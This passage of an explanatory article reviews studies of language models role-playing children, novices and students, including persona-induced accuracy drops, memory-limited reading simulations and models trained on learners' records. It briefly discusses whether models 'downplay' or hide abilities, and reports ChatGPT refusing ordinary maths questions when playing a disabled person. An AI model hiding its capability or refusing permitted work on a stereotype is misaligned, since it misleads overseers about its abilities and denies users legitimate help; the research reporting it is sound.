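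The word "downplay" in the title suggests that the model hides an ability, as in the staged-error account. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls that wording a shortcut for the less catchy claim that models can simulate entities with various cognitive abilities. The rise in correct answers fits either description. Young children's failure on this test is among the best-known findings in developmental psychology, and the test often has only two locations. A model that has learned about the finding can imitate a three-year-old by naming the wrong location, without working through the story as a child would.

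The answer may also depend on how the prompt introduces the child. *Developing ChatGPT's Theory of Mind* reports that ChatGPT, when asked what a 3-year-old would think, wrongly credited the child with understanding a false belief. When told to "pretend" to be a 3-year-old, it gave the right answer and justification. This was one informal test of an early chatbot, but it is a reason to try several wordings, as Salewski and colleagues did.

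### Rejecting a stereotype and acting on it

Some roles imply nothing about ability but have still changed how well models reason. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave models 19 identities based on disability, religion, race, gender and politics, then tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. As the researchers note, none of these identities is a reason to expect a lower score.

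They focused on a June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. When it played a physically disabled person, its accuracy was on average a third lower than when it played an able-bodied person, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 sets. Some roles, including a man, a woman and a Caucasian person, caused no significant drop overall. Playing "a human" gave about the same accuracy as playing no role.

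When the model played a disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals. One refusal was an apology that a physically disabled person could not do mathematical calculations. Yet when asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the model answered that it does not. An evaluation that used only direct questions would have missed the problem.

Gupta and colleagues looked for effects beyond refusals by comparing pairs of roles on the questions that the model had answered in both. The gap between the disabled and able-bodied roles shrank, but large differences remained for several pairs. On college mathematics, the model's accuracy was 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. This was one of the more extreme results and came from a single run with one wording of the instruction, so its exact size means little. Still, a reader of these answers would have seen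 ordinary mistakes with no mention of politics.

The researchers also tried to remove the effect. Telling the model not to refuse, to avoid stereotypes or to treat the role as equal in competence to any human made little or no difference. Adding a relevant occupation to the role worked much better. For history questions, for example, they changed "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian". This suggests that accuracy depended on how much competence the model associated with the role.

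The instructions may have encouraged this. One of the three told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", leaving those abilities up to the model. The drop varied with the instruction. For the disabled role, it averaged 40% across the instructions and was 53% with one of them.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the most capable, GPT-4-Turbo, had the smallest share of affected roles (42%, compared with 80% for the main ChatGPT-3.5 version). The results show that a role can affect reasoning even when nobody asks the model to make mistakes, but they can't show how often this happens in current models.

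### An undergraduate who chooses what to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues tested later models with a role close to "act like an undergraduate". They used a potion-brewing game that 175 people had already played. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions, selects two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe was right. The recipes never change, and knowing some of them helps with others.

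The game starts with 12 practice turns on assigned potions. The player then has 144 turns to brew whatever potions they like, and then takes a surprise test on all the recipes. Participants got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes.

People typically learned several recipes and then rehearsed them in turn, choosing the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time. GPT-5 did so 93% of the time. It usually found a recipe that worked for an easy potion and kept brewing it. As a result, 87% of its attempts during the free turns succeeded, but it got only 22% right on the surprise test, compared with 64% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were much closer to people's, and it got 99% right on the test.

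In a separate run, the researchers told three models to act as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit. The student doesn't know what the study is about, but wants to do well and answers as a typical undergraduate would. The table gives the average for people and each model's average over 50 games, before and after adding the role to the model's instructions.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
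|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same potion as on the last turn | 54% | 53% → 33% | 93% → 95% | 94% → 94% |
| Potion with only two ingredients | 61% | 62% → 55% | 93% → 92% | 88% → 87% |
| Full cycles through the six potions | 2.0 | 1.6 → 10.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Ingredients tried in listed order | 13.4 times | 3.6 → 1.4 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 2.2 → 1.3 |
| Correct on the surprise test | 64% | 99% → 98% | 22% → 23% | 19% → 20% |

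The role barely changed GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B. It changed Gemini 2.5 Pro a lot, but made it less like real students on most of these measures. Gemini's median number of full cycles rose from 1 to 12, enough to fill half of the free turns. Gemini behaved like an unusually diligent student, perhaps because the prompt said that the student wanted to do well.

The change may have little to do with being a student. When Molinaro and colleagues told Gemini to reason step by step instead of giving it the role, it also repeated potions less (30% of the time) and completed more cycles (4.4 on average). They suggest that reasoning helped the model find the recipes sooner, which left more turns to practise them. The role could have had a similar effect, since Gemini's success rate during the free turns rose from 70% to 77%.

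The fourth row of the table comes closest to measuring problem-solving method. Many people looked for a recipe by trying ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, such as first and second, then first and third, so they only had to remember their last attempt. The undergraduate role did not limit the models' memory. They could see every earlier attempt in the prompt, so they had less need for this system. But they still did not adopt it when the researchers cut the visible history to as few as 12 turns.

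### Novice and expert cooks

The roles in a cooking simulation were more specific than the one in the potion game, which gave no instructions on how the student should choose. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated kitchens to test AI assistants that watch a person work and give advice. A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, plays the person, planning their actions and deciding when they speak. Its prompt sets the person's skill, trust in AI, speed, and willingness to be interrupted.

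The paper presents two pairs of example games, each with a novice and an expert making the same dish in the same kitchen with the same assistant. In the burrito pair, the novice begins by asking "What should I start with?" and asks again after adding the tortilla and the rice. The expert starts alone and asks only for an alert when the rice is done. When the assistant later says to add the steak, the expert replies that it is already on the plate. The expert finishes in 331 units of simulated time and the novice in 397. The gap is larger for fish and chips, which takes the expert 346 units and the novice 594.

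The two cooks act differently as well as talk differently, since one plans the meal and the other waits for each step. But low-skill users are instructed to ask often what to do next, and high-skill users are instructed to plan ahead. The model is therefore following a description of behaviour, not just a level of skill, as with Raphael's written subtraction rule.

The cooks also differed in more than skill. The novice had high trust in AI, the expert had low trust, and they had different preferences. Across the simulated users, those who wanted step-by-step help asked for guidance in about 44% of their remarks, compared with 18% for those who wanted few interruptions. That preference alone could explain many of the novice's questions. The prompts also allowed for planning tools that depended on the persona. The simulation inserted many of the cooking mistakes by taking over the cook's actions,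 so such mistakes are not evidence of the role's effect.

Zheng and colleagues compared the simulated cooks with 45 people. The people succeeded in 50% of their first games without an assistant and 79% of their last. Simulated novices succeeded 25% of the time and simulated experts every time. The comparison is loose because the human results come from the same people before and after some practice, whereas the simulated cooks were described as either novices or experts. It suggests the roles exaggerate the effect of skill, at least compared with what people gain from a few games. The simulated cooks also spoke about 30 times as often as the people did.

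A simulated cook can also say one thing and do another, because the model gives its remarks and its actions separately. In another example, an expert making fish and chips announces a plan to add lettuce, as the simulation had instructed. The assistant warns that the kitchen will reject the dish, and the cook replies "I'm adding the lettuce anyway" but never adds it. Someone who read only the conversation would think the cook had ignored the advice.

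### Why choices may move more easily than methods

A role may change a model's choices more than its mathematical methods because many choices are closer to even. Suppose a role divides the odds of a model's usual response by *e*, or about 2.7. If the model normally gives that response 50% of the time, its share falls to 27%. If the model normally gives it 99.9% of the time, the same change in odds lowers its share only to 99.7%, and detecting that drop would take thousands of runs.

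Training for correct answers probably makes a model very likely to give the usual response to a familiar maths problem, while developers have little reason to train it to prefer one slot machine or potion. But a model can have a strong default even when no answer is right. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B almost always repeated their last potion, and the student role hardly affected them. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its last potion about half the time, and the role had a large effect. This would make sense if roles mainly change choices when the options are already about equally likely, but three models are too few to establish the pattern.

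Gupta and colleagues found that a role can lower a model's accuracy even when the questions have right answers. Yet in Li and colleagues' later test, GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly better on SAT maths as a "weak student" than without a role. The studies used different model versions, questions and instructions, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. One plausible reason for the different results is that Gupta and colleagues' instructions stressed staying true to the role, and the model often did so by refusing to answer, which is easier than finding a believable wrong solution.

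Stereotypes are another likely reason. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traced role-playing responses to the training texts that most affected them. The results supported the view that models role-play by imitating examples and by learning from explicit descriptions of how certain kinds of agents behave. It is easy to find texts saying that toddlers try things out, beginners ask for help, and good students practise. It must be much harder to find texts showing which equation a first-year student would write first for a particular problem about a block on a slope.

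A stereotype can change a model's behaviour without making it realistic. The student Gemini played was more diligent than real students, and the simulated cooks were far more talkative than real ones. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the stereotypes were false. A change in choices is good evidence that a role affects more than tone, but not that it makes the model more like real people.

If roles mainly affect close choices, a novice prompt should change a model's method most on problems that the model already solves in more than one way. Suppose one model uses energy in 60% of its answers to a slope problem and another uses it in 99%. If a novice prompt divided the odds of using energy by *e*, the first share would fall to 36% but the second only to 97%. An experiment on the second model could easily miss an effect that would be obvious in the first.

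## Other ways to make a model work like a novice

A user who wants a solution without conservation of energy doesn't have to hope that the word "beginner" will rule it out. Here are two invented prompts for the block on the frictionless slope:

- "Act like a beginner. How fast is the block moving at the bottom?"
- "Use only forces and constant-acceleration formulas. How fast is the block moving at the bottom?"

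With the first prompt, the model has to guess what a beginner would do, and many beginners have already met conservation of energy. The second prompt rules it out, and a reader can quickly check the answer for *mgh*. A model that follows the second prompt should still get 4.43 m/s and may still sound like an expert, because the prompt restricts the method without requiring hesitation or mistakes. A user who also wants a beginner's mistake can describe it in the prompt, for example "find the time, then divide the distance by the time", which gives 2.2 m/s.

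The easiest alternative to giving a model a novice role is to name the method it should use. Researchers have also limited the knowledge a model can use or the information it receives, and have trained models on real students' work.

### Telling a model which method to use

*PhySense* tested instructions that pushed models towards expert methods. Its 380 problems are easy for a physicist who spots the right principle. In one, equal resistors join 25 points in a square grid. Two opposite corners are at 0 and *V* volts, and a third corner is at *V*/2. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the third corner swaps the other two, so every point on that diagonal must be at *V*/2. A solver who misses the symmetry has to find 22 unknown voltages.

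The researchers gave the problems to seven models with three prompts: a plain one, one with a hint such as "Consider the inherent symmetries of the system", and one that told the model to avoid complex computation and reason from principles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tokens for three reasoning models.

| Model | Correct: plain | Correct: hint | Correct: no heavy computation | Tokens: plain | Tokens: hint | Tokens: no heavy computation |
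|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 8,085 | 8,332 | 7,665 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 28.4 | 29.5 | 24.7 | 17,550 | 18,220 | 17,879 |
| o4-mini-high | 35.3 | 35.8 | 32.4 | 7,988 | 6,991 | 6,406 |

The researchers estimate that a physicist's solution would take about 100 tokens. If the models had replaced long calculations with short arguments, their token counts should have dropped sharply. Telling them to avoid heavy computation shortened o4-mini-high's answers by 20%, but DeepSeek-R1's by only 5%, and Claude's became slightly longer. Claude and o4-mini-high also lost 3 or 4 points of accuracy. The hint helped GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, more than it helped any of these three, raising its accuracy from 16.1% to 22.9%, or about 26 more problems.

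Token counts are a rough guide to which method a model used, since it can find the short argument and then check it at length. The researchers did not sort the solutions by method, but they printed some of them. In a problem about a chain of quantum spins, o4-mini-high argued from symmetry with all three prompts, so the instruction had little to change. GPT-4.1 with the hint picked all the correct statements, but justified one of them with a symmetry that the chain doesn't have. In a problem about charges on a honeycomb lattice, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the hint but named no symmetry. It wrote that it could not justify an answer, but still listed eight options.

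A model can't follow a hint about symmetry unless it finds the right symmetry. The instruction "Use only forces" is easier to follow because it calls for a routine the model has already learned well. The *PhySense* results therefore probably underestimate how well models follow instructions to use a simpler method. SCALAR's instructions about reasoning style, which hardly affected scores, were also less specific than an instruction that names a formula.

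### Counting cases instead of using a formula

Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, tried a method that suits beginners. In a puzzle for schoolchildren, a girl has left a card in one of three books. The card is in book 3, next to the cat, 90% of the time. The cat says the card is not next to it. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time otherwise.

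A pupil can solve this with natural frequencies, which means counting cases. In 100 cases, the card is next to the cat 90 times, and the cat denies it in 18 of them. The card is elsewhere 10 times, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. The cat therefore makes its statement in 27 cases, and the card is next to it in 18 of them, or two-thirds. Bayes' theorem, the usual formula in statistics courses, gives the same result:

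*P = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.27 = 2/3*

Araya gave the puzzle to Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with four prompts. The first contained only the puzzle. The second told the model to use natural frequencies, the third added a plastic block for each of 100 cases, and the fourth added two colours of block and asked for an explanation suited to a 12-year-old.

None of the models counted cases without being told to, and two of their four answers to the first prompt were wrong (Gemini answered it twice). All nine answers to the other prompts named the right book. So naming the method did not reduce accuracy, but the test was easy, because a solver who looks only at the 90% also chooses book 3, and every prompt asked whether "book 3" was correct.

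The models only partly followed the instructions. When told to use natural frequencies, Gemini mentioned 100 scenarios but didn't count them, so little changed except the wording. The o3-mini model solved the puzzle with Bayes' theorem and then again by counting. DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to percentages and finally gave a probability of 50%. When told to use blocks, DeepSeek-R1 first found the answer with Bayes' theorem and then worked it out again with blocks. Its answers grew from 2,786 words to between 5,504 and 8,457, while o3-mini's became shorter.

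Araya used one puzzle and mostly a single run per prompt, so these results show what can happen, not how often. They also show that someone who reads only the final solution could overestimate how closely the model followed the method. One check is to give the model a problem that the permitted method can't solve. On the curved slope, for example, a model that uses conservation of energy to reach 4.43 m/s has ignored the restriction.

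### Writing down what the student knows

An instruction about which method to use covers one type of problem. To simulate a student over a whole course, a designer has to decide what the student knows, and Yuan and colleagues want every designer to publish that decision. Their epistemic state specification covers the knowledge, strategies and resources the student can use, the causes of the student's systematic errors, and how any of this changes with teaching. They distinguish five levels, but the examples in the table are not theirs.

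| Level | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing | "Act like an undergraduate" |
| E1 | A fixed set of knowledge, skills or errors | A list of mastered and missing algebra skills |
| E2 | Knowledge that grows with progress through a course | A student who can use energy methods from week 6 |
| E3 | Stable misconceptions or partial procedures that cause the errors | Raphael's subtraction rule |
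| E4 | Knowledge and learning fitted to data from real students | A model trained on students' records over time |

For the sloping block, an E3 specification could give the student *F = ma*, *s = ½at²* and "speed is distance over time", but not conservation of energy. It could add that the student mistakes average speed for final speed until a teacher explains the difference. The simulation can then be tested, because the student should answer 2.2 m/s for the 2-metre slope and 3.3 m/s, instead of the correct 6.6, for a 4.5-metre slope. Changing the block to a sledge should not affect the answer. Yuan and colleagues recommend testing with both problems that share the same structure and rewordings of the same problem.

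They also warn that if a simulated pupil masters a difficult idea after one simple hint, trainee teachers may conclude that hints are enough, and the practice becomes a "pedagogical placebo".

However, a model may not follow a specification in its prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite largely ignored the list of skills that An and colleagues gave it. Yuan and colleagues suggest keeping a record of the student's state outside the language model, with explicit rules for updating it, but they did not build or test such a system.

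### A fifth-grader with room for four facts

A designer has more control when the model needs information from the prompt, because the designer can remove that information. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken did this with reading tests. They collected 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The tests contained 156 short texts and 750 multiple-choice, true-or-false and checkbox questions about them. The researchers set out to simulate the 1,198 pupils in half of the 80 classes. These pupils got 68.7% of their answers right, compared with 66.1% for the pupils in the other classes.

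The basic prompt told the model to answer as a typical fifth-grader in Norway who "may not always answer correctly". Six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference to the two models tested that way.

The models also failed to reproduce the spread of pupils' scores, since nearly every simulated child did almost perfectly. Balog and Bakken measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and increases as they differ. The divergence between the two halves of the real pupils was 0.006. Random guessing came closer to the real pupils' spread than any of the models did, with a divergence of 0.52, compared with 0.63 to 0.77 for the models.

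The researchers then split each test into two steps:

1. The model reads the text and lists at most four facts that it expects to need. It doesn't see the questions yet.
2. The researchers remove the text. The model sees a question and its own list, and must answer from the list alone.

The limit of four comes from psychological research on working memory, which suggests that adults can hold about four items at once and children of this age four or fewer. A second version imitates a pupil who searches the text for an answer. In the first step, the model sees the question as well as the text, but can list only two facts.

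The table shows how far each model's average score was from the pupils' average, in percentage points. The last three columns show the correlation between the questions' difficulty for the model and for the pupils.

| Model | Gap: role only | Gap: four facts | Gap: two facts, question known | Correlation: role only | Correlation: four facts | Correlation: two facts, question known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
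| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The four-fact limit closed more than half of the gap for every model and almost 90% of it for two of them. It also made the spread of scores much more realistic, with divergences between 0.09 and 0.19. The two-fact version was better at identifying hard questions, but it hardly lowered the scores, because two well-chosen facts are usually enough to answer a question the model has already seen.

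The correlations are still low. The two halves of the real pupils had a correlation of 0.90. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because checkbox questions are hard for both guessers and pupils. No model did better than guessing on this measure with the four-fact limit, and four of the six models did only slightly better with the two-fact limit.

Balog and Bakken also used two models to test whether simpler tricks would work as well. They told the models to act as a below-average reader who gets 65% to 70% of questions right. Llama 3.3 70B didn't follow this instruction, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the pupils' average, and its correlation of 0.34 was higher than with the four-fact limit.

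Another control changed randomly chosen correct answers to wrong ones (about 29% of them for Llama) until the average score matched the pupils'. The resulting spread of scores was nearly as realistic as with the memory limit (a divergence of 0.10 compared with 0.09), so a realistic spread is weak evidence that a model reads like a pupil. The random changes were worse than the four-fact limit at reproducing which questions were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.30 for Llama.

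In a third control, the model listed 12 facts and the researchers kept four at random. This worked about as well as letting the model choose its four, so the number of facts mattered more than which facts were chosen.

The memory limit changes how the model answers, because it has to work without most of the text. But a professor with the same four facts would also fail many of the questions. A child may remember a trivial detail, misunderstand a sentence or miss the point, whereas the model picks sensible facts and paraphrases them accurately. Balog and Bakken make the same reservation, and claim only that restricting information brings the model's results closer to those of real pupils.

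The technique would also be hard to use for the sloping block problem, because the whole problem fits into one sentence and the knowledge a beginner lacks is in the model's weights.

### Training a model on one learner's record

Training can change a model's weights. For StudentSim, Yang and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the pooled records of 100 or 200 learners in one subject. They then made a separate copy for each of 60 other learners and trained it further on that person's work. These 60 learners were 30 online chess players, 15 people writing essays in English as a second language and 15 maths students.

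The researchers tested each copy on work by the same learner that it had not been trained on. They compared it with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, whose prompts included the learner's profile. For essays and maths, they also compared it with the original Qwen3-4B, using the same kind of prompt. The chess and maths figures are the percentage of moves or answer choices that matched the learner's. The essay figure is a score out of 100 for how closely the rate and types of error matched the learner's.

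| Subject | Qwen3-4B, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted | GPT-5.4, prompted | Qwen3-4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | – | 21.6 | 23.2 | 51.5 |
| English essays | 51.3 | 47.2 | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Maths | 49.2 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 63.8 |

The biggest gain was in chess. In one position where three players chose three different moves, the trained copies predicted all three and GPT-5.4 predicted none. Chess also had the most data, with 1,000 training records per player compared with 153 per maths student and 73 per essay writer.

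In maths, the trained copies matched only about 26 more answers out of 990 than GPT-5.4 did. They gained almost 15 points over the same small model before training, which is the fairer comparison of training with prompting because the underlying model is the same.

The trained copies also switched to the right answer more often after a tutor's comment. In maths, they did so 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence of how real students respond, because the records pair each mistake with the correct answer, not with what the student did after hearing the comment, and a language model wrote the comments for chess and maths. Training on these records teaches a model to accept correction, whereas Do and colleagues' training rewarded models for keeping a wrong answer when the feedback was irrelevant.

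A simulated student that is easy to teach may still be useful for training a tutor. Yang and colleagues trained one chess tutor with feedback from StudentSim and another with feedback from GPT-5.4 playing the student. Chess players judged 90.5% of the first tutor's comments to be free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% of the second's. But the first tutor's training also penalised descriptions that misrepresented the board, which could explain much of the difference.

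### Training on students' programs

In *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026) studied the same Berkeley programming course as *ParaStudent*. They trained small models on 6,911 programs that 445 students submitted in one semester, then tested the models on students from another semester. Each model received up to ten of a student's earlier attempts, along with feedback from an AI tutor, and generated the next attempt.

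One version of each model learned from the programs alone. The other also learned to write the student's thoughts before writing the program. Nobody had recorded the students' thoughts, so GPT-5 made them up based on the student's next program.

The researchers compared the programs using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one set of values would have to shift to match the other. If every student passed 20% of the automatic tests and every simulated student passed 80%, the distance would be 0.60. The table gives distances for the share of tests passed and for the depth of the syntax tree. New problems are those that were not in the training data.

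| Model | Tests passed: familiar problems | Tests passed: new problems | Tree depth: familiar problems | Tree depth: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on programs | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on thoughts and programs | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Training brought both measures much closer to the students'. It also made progress from one attempt to the next more realistic. On two problems the researchers examined closely, real students failed most tests at first and improved sharply near the end. Prompted models passed about 80% of tests from the first attempt, while the trained models followed the students' pattern fairly well.

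These distances compare groups, so a model could do well on them by failing as often as the students, even if it failed in different places. The models that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on tutoring chats came close to students' wording but rarely matched their individual errors.

The invented thoughts improved much less than the programs. Niousha and colleagues had another model break each passage of thoughts into separate claims and check whether the student's next edit reflected them. On familiar problems, 51.8% of the best trained model's claims were confirmed, against 49.6% for the best prompted model. On new problems, the figures were 57.9% and 56.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce. A stronger model did not guarantee more student-like thoughts, though GPT-5 did not score lowest on either set among prompted models with at least 7 or 8 billion weights.

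GPT-5 scored 45.5% on familiar problems, lower than four much smaller prompted models did. The training data may partly explain why the trained models gained so little. Niousha and colleagues warn that GPT-5 may have attributed more orderly thoughts to students than they really had, and suggest checking such thoughts against recordings of students thinking aloud.

### Choosing and checking an approach

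A teacher who wants a worked solution that a class can follow only needs to tell the model which methods are allowed and who the reader is, as in "use only forces and constant-acceleration formulas, and explain each step to a first-year student". The model doesn't need to simulate a student. The teacher should then check the working for formulas that aren't allowed.

A simulated pupil for trainee teachers needs a written procedure, a few worked examples of it, and instructions for what the pupil does when a teacher objects. Before anyone practises on the pupil, the designer should try several kinds of question. For a pupil with Raphael's subtraction rule, these could be:

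- a new problem on which the rule fails, such as 432 − 158, where the pupil should answer 326 instead of 274
- the same problem in other words, such as giving away 158 of 432 stickers
- a problem on which the rule works, such as 87 − 34
- a bare "try again", after which the pupil should keep the wrong answer

The designer should repeat these questions late in a long conversation, because Xu and colleagues found that the model departed from the profile more often when it also had the earlier conversation.

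Test designers who need believable wrong options can describe an error, have the model carry it out, and then check the arithmetic. Predicting which questions pupils will find hard is more difficult. Designers should first try the model on old questions with known results and compare its predictions with a crude rule based on the question format, because several simulations in the reading study looked realistic on average but predicted difficulty no better than guessing. For reading tests, both memory limits are worth trying, since the four-fact version gave better overall scores and the two-fact version predicted difficulty better.

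Researchers who want to draw conclusions about real learners have the most reason to train a model on real students' work, if they have enough records and permission to use them. They should test the model on new students and new problems, and compare it with the same model without the training. They need to compare individual answers as well as averages. Comparing the students with a second group of real students shows how close a good simulation could get. If the claim is about how learners solve problems, people still have to read the solutions and classify the methods used.
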